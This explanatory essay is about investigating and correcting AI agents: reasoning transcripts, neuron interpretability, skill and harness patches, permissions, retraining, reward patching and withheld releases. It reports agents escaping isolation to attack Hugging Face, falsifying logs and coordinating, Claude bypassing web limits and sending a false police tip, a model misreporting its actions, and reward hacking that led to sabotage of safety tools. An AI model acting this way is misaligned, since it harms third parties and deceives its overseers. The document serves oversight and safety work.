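In practice, investigators combine an agent's reasoning with other evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which agents were meant to work in isolation. Many found a way to communicate, and some went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) about what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI. One of the three came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

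OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted on a shared message board. Outsiders usually get less, because a developer may release only a summary of the reasoning. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can remove the hesitations and corrections that a monitor needs and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was.

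The investigators could establish the scale and organisation of the incident from the records. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. By matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators found that one agent had become a coordinator. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it.

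The reasoning was most useful for explaining why the agents went to so much trouble, which would have been puzzling from their actions alone. Many had a task that was impossible to complete as instructed. They could already produce the required answer by cheating, but their reasoning and messages showed that they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject it. METR's understanding is that OpenAI never implemented such a check. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and that they had recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

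This account of the motive would be wrong if the agents left an important reason out of their writing, as the models in the hint experiments often did. But the investigators could also compare the reasoning with the messages the agents wrote to other agents and the actions they then took, which is stronger evidence than the reasoning alone.

To test how complete their records were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some transcripts had gaps or stopped early, and some communication took place elsewhere.

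They were less sure that the records were genuine. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries so that the log showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. They found no sign of larger tampering, but could not rule out that it had happened or that agents had deleted messages or logs. A speech recogniser in a pipeline cannot alter its transcript afterwards, so engineers never had to consider this problem.

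Another problem was that most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation. One reader missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist, and a third described a deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. METR found that the readers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and it could not rule out that the readers had lied.

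The transcripts also could not show how training had contributed. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests, but the investigation did not cover this. Testing that explanation would require comparing them with agents trained differently. Readers of METR's report have even less evidence than the investigators did, because OpenAI limited the report to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning and the investigators had to paraphrase the rest.

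### Reading single neurons

An auditor who can examine a model's internal numbers does not have to rely on what the model writes. The smallest natural unit to examine is the neuron. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons, and each neuron calculates one number, its activation, from the numbers entering the block. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the running state that the layers share.

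For years most researchers thought that single neurons were unreadable. One neuron in an early image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to separate these concepts, and have used them to study hallucinations in Gemma and Whisper. An autoencoder only approximates the network, however.

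In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

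Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to mix concepts developed from a single idea. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes, and Cammarata warns against relying on the exact number.

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also supports the general claim, by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in texts about the Gospels. The mixture looks arbitrary from the activations alone, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, as the tool's name or as the author of the fourth Gospel.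 Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

A good description of a neuron should also predict when it will be active. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text is seldom related to the neuron. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, and recovered 73% of the recoverable performance lost by switching the neuron off.

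Results like these depend on what researchers mean by a readable neuron. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists several tests in use, such as whether a neuron responds to a coherent set of inputs, whether it has a short description and whether it plays a single causal role. A neuron can pass one test and fail another, and an auditor mainly needs to know its causal role.

### From a neuron to a decision

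Suppose the auditor of the expense agent finds a neuron that responds to mentions of directors and was active when the agent approved the dinner. This shows that the model represented the claimant's position, but not that the position decided the outcome. To test that, the auditor would have to switch the neuron off and run the agent on the claim again. If the agent still approves it, other neurons may carry the same information, or the position may not have mattered.

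The number of neurons involved makes this difficult. Tigges and colleagues found that their model worked almost as well with only its strongest 7.8% of neuron activations, but that was still 320 neurons per layer for every token. Over a run of 1,000 tokens, one layer would have 320,000 activations to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore have readable neurons and still be harder to explain.

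Shone and Dunlap found that facts are also spread over many neurons. Researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. Circuit tracing aims to find which neurons influence one another and the final answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons allow descriptions as compact as those from sparse autoencoders, then built a tracing method that works directly on neurons.

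Finding the cause of a decision can still fail when the behaviour is easy to detect. Li and colleagues tried to locate the part of DeepSeek-14B through which an expert's endorsement changed its answers. They used activation patching, which copies internal numbers from a run without the endorsement into a run with it. If $m$ is the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the endorsed one, the share of the original preference that a patch restores is

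$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}.$$

If the endorsement moves $m$ from 4 to −2 and the patch brings it back to 1, the patch has restored half of the lost preference. A patch at the right place should restore much more in cases where the endorsement changed the answer than in similar cases where it did not.

The researchers ran seven such tests. An initial scan found promising places, but the effect disappeared when they tested those places on their own and on new cases. The cause may be spread across the network, or the tests may have been too crude to find it. The researchers could detect the changed answers perfectly but could not identify a part of the model to correct.

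Neurons can help an auditor who does not have a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared fine-tuned models with the originals neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden in them. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped to check methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, most of which appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

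## Correcting a trained agent

After finding the faulty step in an agent's run, or a sign of trouble in its reasoning, an engineer has to change something so that the fault does not return. In a phrase-based translator, the fix was often to delete a row of the phrase table. An agent has no phrase table, but engineers can correct it in at least five places. The table below shows a correction in each place for the invented agent that overpaid a supplier by €200 because it looked for credit notes in last year's folder.

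| Place | Correction for the invoice agent | Pipeline property it partly restores |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions and skills | Tell it to search this year's folder | Readable stages, since a person can read and edit the text that guides the agent |
| Harness code | Have a program search both folders and subtract any credit notes | Enforceable constraints, and readable stages where code fixes the order of steps |
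| Permissions and environment | Let the payment tool pay only approved suppliers, up to a daily limit | Limits on the worst errors |
| Weights | Train the model further on correct invoice runs | Faithfulness to the input |
| Release | Stop using the model | Limits on the worst errors, at the cost of everything the model does well |

The rows are ordered from the smallest change to the largest, but a small change can still have wide effects. None of the five fully restores local repair.

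### Written instructions and skills

The easiest way to correct a trained agent is to add a sentence to its instructions. Many developers now keep such instructions in skills, which are folders containing a main document on how to do a type of task, often with scripts and reference files.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Skill*, had language models write these corrections from records of an agent's runs:

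1. The agent attempts 200 spreadsheet tasks using an existing skill, in this case one that Anthropic publishes.
2. For each run, another copy of the model proposes a patch, a short edit to the skill. If the run failed, this analyst can open the spreadsheet, compare it with the correct answer and test a fix. It drops any failure it cannot explain.
3. The model merges the patches in groups of up to 32, and favours advice that recurs across many runs.

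On 200 new tasks, a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters succeeded 27.7% of the time without a skill, 48.3% with Anthropic's skill and 69.8% with the patched version. A smaller Qwen model succeeded 19.0% of the time without a skill, 9.7% with Anthropic's and 29.7% with the patched version. Because the same skill can help one model and hurt another, a developer who changes the model has to test the skill again.

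The researchers also tried adding patches one at a time over ten rounds, each time keeping the patch that helped most on a sample of 32 tasks. In one round, 57 tasks went from failure to success and 21 from success to failure. In another, the counts were 26 and 46. The patches had come from other tasks, and none had targeted the tasks that broke. The researchers found that most of the repairs were related to the patch's advice and most of the breakages were not.

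Some of these changes must be due to chance, because an agent's results vary from run to run. With Anthropic's original skill, the larger model's success rate had a standard deviation of 8.1 points across three repeats, or about 16 tasks in 200. The net loss of 20 tasks in the worse round is not much larger. A fair count of the damage would subtract the tasks that break when nobody changes the skill.

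By the three tests of a local repair, the patches seem to generalise well, but their locality is poor. One likely reason is that the agent reads the skill's main document for every spreadsheet task, so it sees a sentence about dates even when it is deleting rows.

Patches also affect one another, much as the parts of the captioning pipeline did. Merging all the patches at once gave better results than any sequence of single additions. A search over combinations did better still on most measures, but it required rerunning the agent for each combination.

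A written correction is only as good as the diagnosis behind it. Ni and colleagues compared their analysts, who could open the files, with a simpler version that read only the log of a failed run. The two strongly agreed about the cause in only 4 of 33 failures. When the log contained an error message about parsing, the log reader attributed the failure to that error 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the analysts. In the invented invoice run, such a log reader might have written a rule about spaces in account numbers.

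More than half of the 323 patches in one experiment contained the same advice to recalculate the formulas after writing to a spreadsheet and then reopen the file to check them. An agent that has read this advice can still skip these steps. If a step should follow every write, a program can run it every time.

### Moving steps back into code

The engineering executive Will Larson describes such a change in *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks*. Larson's company had an agent that received automatic alerts about security holes in the company's software. It was supposed to pick out the critical ones, work out which team owned the affected code, and message that team. It was good at finding the owners, but it kept including alerts of only high or medium severity. Larson repeatedly rewrote the prompt, adding lines that began "CRITICAL: you must", but some of these alerts still got through.

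The new version is a workflow:

1. A script reads the severity of each alert and discards everything that is not a priority.
2. Code groups the remaining alerts by project.
3. An agent works out who owns each project.
4. A second agent writes the message.

Larson reports that this works every time. That is one practitioner's judgement, without counts. It presumably refers to the filtering, because an agent could still name the wrong owner. But the filtering no longer depends on a model. Severity is a labelled field in the alert, so a one-line comparison gives the right answer whenever the label is right.

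The change also restores an intermediate output that people can read. If a team complains about a message, an engineer can look at the list the script produced, correct it and rerun the later steps, as with the transcript in a speech pipeline. With the old agent, the engineer would have had to search its trajectory for the point where it decided to include the alert.

Larson recommends starting with an agent, watching where it has trouble, and then moving as much as possible into code. Only steps that someone can specify in advance can be moved this way. Finding a code owner may mean checking an ownership file, then the recent changes, then something else, so Larson left that step to the agent.

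### Learned edits to the harness

A harness can also change an agent's behaviour without fixing the order of its steps. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-R1*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters to write such changes. The agent's own model stays as it is, and the editor adds code at up to four points:

- At the start of a task, code can set up the information the agent begins with.
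- Before each decision, it can add advice or reminders to what the agent reads.
- Before each action, it can correct the action's format, rewrite it or block it.
- After each result, it can notice that the agent is stuck and start a recovery.

The editor receives a summary of failed runs from a batch of $n$ tasks and writes a patch. The agent then repeats the whole batch with the patch installed, and the editor's reward is

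$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i^{P}-R_i^{0}\right),$$

where $R_i^0$ is the agent's score on task $i$ before the patch and $R_i^P$ is its score afterwards. If success scores 1 and failure 0, a patch that repairs three tasks in ten and breaks one earns 0.2. The batch includes tasks that the agent had already solved, so breaking a task costs the editor as much as repairing one gains. Tasks outside the batch do not count, and Shao and colleagues suggest adding them in future so that the editor learns to avoid damage there too.

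The editor was tested on an online shopping simulation, a text game about household chores and a set of database tasks. It wrote new patches for each of 21 models based on that model's failures. Of the 63 combinations of model and test, 56 improved, 4 did not change and 3 got worse, by at most 2.0 percentage points. The 20 models that had played no part in training gained about 7 points on average.

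In a harder test, the editor saw only ten failures from each of the three environments, and the agent then used the editor's patches on the other 1,270 tasks. The agent's success rate rose by 8.9 points. When the researchers prompted two much larger models to write patches in the same way, the success rate fell by an average of 4.3 points with one and 0.4 with the other. These models' patches often looked sensible, but neither model had been trained on what happens when an agent uses patches.

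An agent's average score can rise even as it gets worse at one kind of task. The table gives the share of household tasks that the main test agent, Qwen3.5-9B, completed.

| Task | Original harness | Edited harness |
|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 66.7% | 81.0% |
| Clean an object and put it away | 16.9% | 58.4% |
| Heat an object and put it away | 28.8% | 43.8% |
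| Cool an object and put it away | 9.2% | 34.5% |
| Move two objects | 47.5% | 39.3% |
| All tasks | 40.6% | 53.2% |

The agent became much better at cleaning and cooling but worse at moving two objects. The drop may be partly due to chance, but a developer whose users mostly needed to move two objects would have good reason to reject the patch.

Shao and colleagues also disabled the code at each of the four points in turn. Removing the code that ran before actions lowered the score by 3.9 points, and removing the code that ran after results lowered it by 3.3. Removing the changes made at the start of a task or before each decision lowered it by only 0.9 and 0.6, respectively. The code that acted on what the agent did was therefore more useful than the code that mostly changed what it read. However, the effects depend on one another, and the patches for the shopping test ran only before actions.

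An engineer can read such a patch before installing it, and the condition at the top of a rule shows when the rule can run. If a rule applies only to payments above €1,000, it won't affect a run with no such payment. That is closer to deleting a phrase-table row than any other correction here. But a patch that adds text to every decision can affect any run, and nobody can be sure what the agent will try after a rule blocks an action.

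### Permissions and the environment

A permission is a rule, enforced outside the model, that sets which tools, files and websites an agent can use and how much money it can spend. A developer can also change the environment, for example by giving the agent a copy of a database instead of the real one.

Anthropic made a correction of this kind in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four things that Claude had done on real systems:

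- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used URL-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone matching the description. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. It still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site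 Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

Anthropic could make this correction without knowing why Claude had sent the tip. A model that cannot reach the internet cannot submit a form to a police department, whatever its reasons, and this is also true of the next model, which may have faults that nobody has found. But Claude's tendencies stay the same wherever it still has web access, and evaluations without live access reveal less about how it behaves when it has that access.

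OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes similar measures. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. Removing internet access is meant to prevent harm, while the halt only limits how long it can continue, since an agent can submit a form in less than 35 seconds.

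What a permission guarantees is quite precise. Suppose the harness carries out an action only if it belongs to a set $P$. Then

$$a_t \in P \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ of every run},$$

where $a_t$ is the action carried out at step $t$, and this holds regardless of what the model writes. It is a hard constraint, unlike a sentence in a skill.

Whether an action is wise depends on the situation. If $A(s)$ is the set of acceptable actions in situation $s$, the permission rules out bad actions only if

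$$P \subseteq A(s) \quad \text{for every situation } s.$$

A useful agent can rarely meet this condition. Paying an approved supplier €1,200 is correct if the supplier has issued no credit notes, but a mistake if it has issued one for €200. If the developer removes that payment from $P$, the agent can no longer make it when it is correct. Similarly, a police tip form is meant for anyone with information, so permission to submit it covers both true and false tips.

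A short grammar could list the acceptable ways to read a number aloud, and an agent's harness can sometimes do the same for actions. For example, a program that adds up the credit notes can calculate the right payment and reject any other. But for most decisions that developers give to agents, such as which team should handle a security alert, nobody has a program that lists the acceptable answers. If developers had one, they would probably use it instead of the agent.

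The guarantee also depends on the software that enforces it. One of Anthropic's four categories involved a software flaw, and the isolation in OpenAI's July cybersecurity test failed. An agent can also combine permitted actions to do something the developer meant to prevent, as when Claude used URL shorteners to get around the limits on its web tool. So a developer has to consider what an agent can do by combining its permissions, which is much harder than checking each one.

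### Retraining the model

Training an agent can improve it more than changing the harness around it. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on the tasks raised its average success from 44.3% to 59.2%, while editing only the harness raised it to 53.6%. Doing both raised it to 64.2%. Broad training also did the most to reduce invented facts in text written from data, so training is the most likely way to make an agent more faithful to the documents it reads.

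Correcting an agent through training is difficult because the effects can spread to unrelated behavior. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, made this widely known by fine-tuning language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from an ordinary weakening of safety training, in which a model only refuses fewer harmful requests. The effect has appeared in several model families and with several fine-tuning methods, including one that adds only a rank-one matrix, the same kind of very small change that rank-one editing makes. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

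*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) later found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models tended to show it more strongly. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the problem and kept over 90% of task performance. Developers could not stop early when a model was available only through a company's fine-tuning service, but a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment smaller, removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

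Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules, and none clearly preserved good behaviour elsewhere for the same training error. The two results may be compatible, since stopping early usually leaves a somewhat higher training error even when the model already does the task well. They also found that a model's activations on a test question, recorded before any fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If that holds up, developers might be able to predict where a planned correction will do damage.

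Repairing the damage with more training is uncertain too. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) put models through repeated rounds of harmful and corrective fine-tuning. It reproduced the original effect, but both the damage and the recovery depended heavily on superficial features of the training text. Corrective training had appeared to work very quickly, but most of that speed disappeared once the study controlled for answer length.

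These experiments mostly used bad examples on purpose, whereas a developer correcting an agent uses examples of good behaviour. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that a well-made correction would make a model hostile. The risk is greater when a developer unknowingly rewards bad behaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper on reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. An experimental model trained on real coding environments began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do these things.

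The main lesson for targeted retraining is to test for side effects as well as for the correction. If a developer trains the invoice agent on 500 correct runs, a test on new invoices will show whether it has learned to look in the right folder, but not whether it has become more willing to mislead a customer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* suggests a better design, which measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour before and after fine-tuning and compares each harmful fine-tune with a matched harmless one. The harmless version shows how much behaviour shifts after any fine-tuning of that size. Developers should also test copies saved during training, because an earlier copy may have the correction without the side effects.

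### Patching the reward

Developers can also correct the signal a model learns from. In reinforcement learning, a second model often scores the agent's behaviour, and the agent can learn to exploit mistakes in those scores. For example, a reward model trained on demonstrations of walking might give a high score to an odd standing pose, and a robot could learn to hold that pose.

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lower the score around such a mistake without retraining the reward model. If $r_0(s)$ is the original reward for a state $s$, the new reward is

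$$r(s) = r_0(s) - \lambda S(s),$$

cut off at zero and at a fixed maximum. $S(s)$ adds up the patches near $s$. Each patch is strongest at the state that someone flagged and fades with distance, measured in the reward model's own internal numbers. With $\lambda = 1$, a patch of strength 0.5 would lower the reward for the standing pose from 0.8 to 0.3, while the reward for a very different posture would stay almost the same.

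Before accepting a patch to the reward, the program checks it against demonstrations of good behaviour, and narrows or rejects it if it would lower the reward those demonstrations receive. This restores something like local repair, but only in the reward. The agent still has to train on the new reward, and nothing limits how that training changes the rest of its behaviour.

The experiments used simulated robots, not language models, and the researchers call the method a soft correction. They add that if a rule is easy to check, checking it directly at every step may be simpler. The patches make more sense where the judgement takes more effort, such as a person's review, because the reward can reuse that judgement without another review.

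### Withholding a model

If no smaller correction is good enough, a developer can decide not to release the model. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

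Permissions can partly contain the second fault. If the harness requires a person's approval before any payment, it doesn't matter whether the agent would have asked. Dishonest reports are harder to prevent this way, although a program could compare what the agent says it did with the log of its tool calls. But OpenAI's customers run its models in harnesses they write themselves, so OpenAI can't count on every customer to have such checks.

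In a pipeline, an engineer who finds that a new translator is worse at numbers can restore the old number rules and keep the rest. GPT-6.1 Astra's better writing and its dishonesty were in the same weights, and OpenAI gave up both. The company has not explained why it did not retrain the model to remove the two faults. It said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable.

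Withholding a model from the public protects its potential users, but the company may still run the model internally. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants its development to be safe in both settings. *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly sets out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation even earlier, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

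Such decisions depend on tests that detect the fault. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It acknowledges that each has weaknesses. For example, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Testing revealed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, but a model with the same faults that behaved well in the tests could have gone on sale in October.
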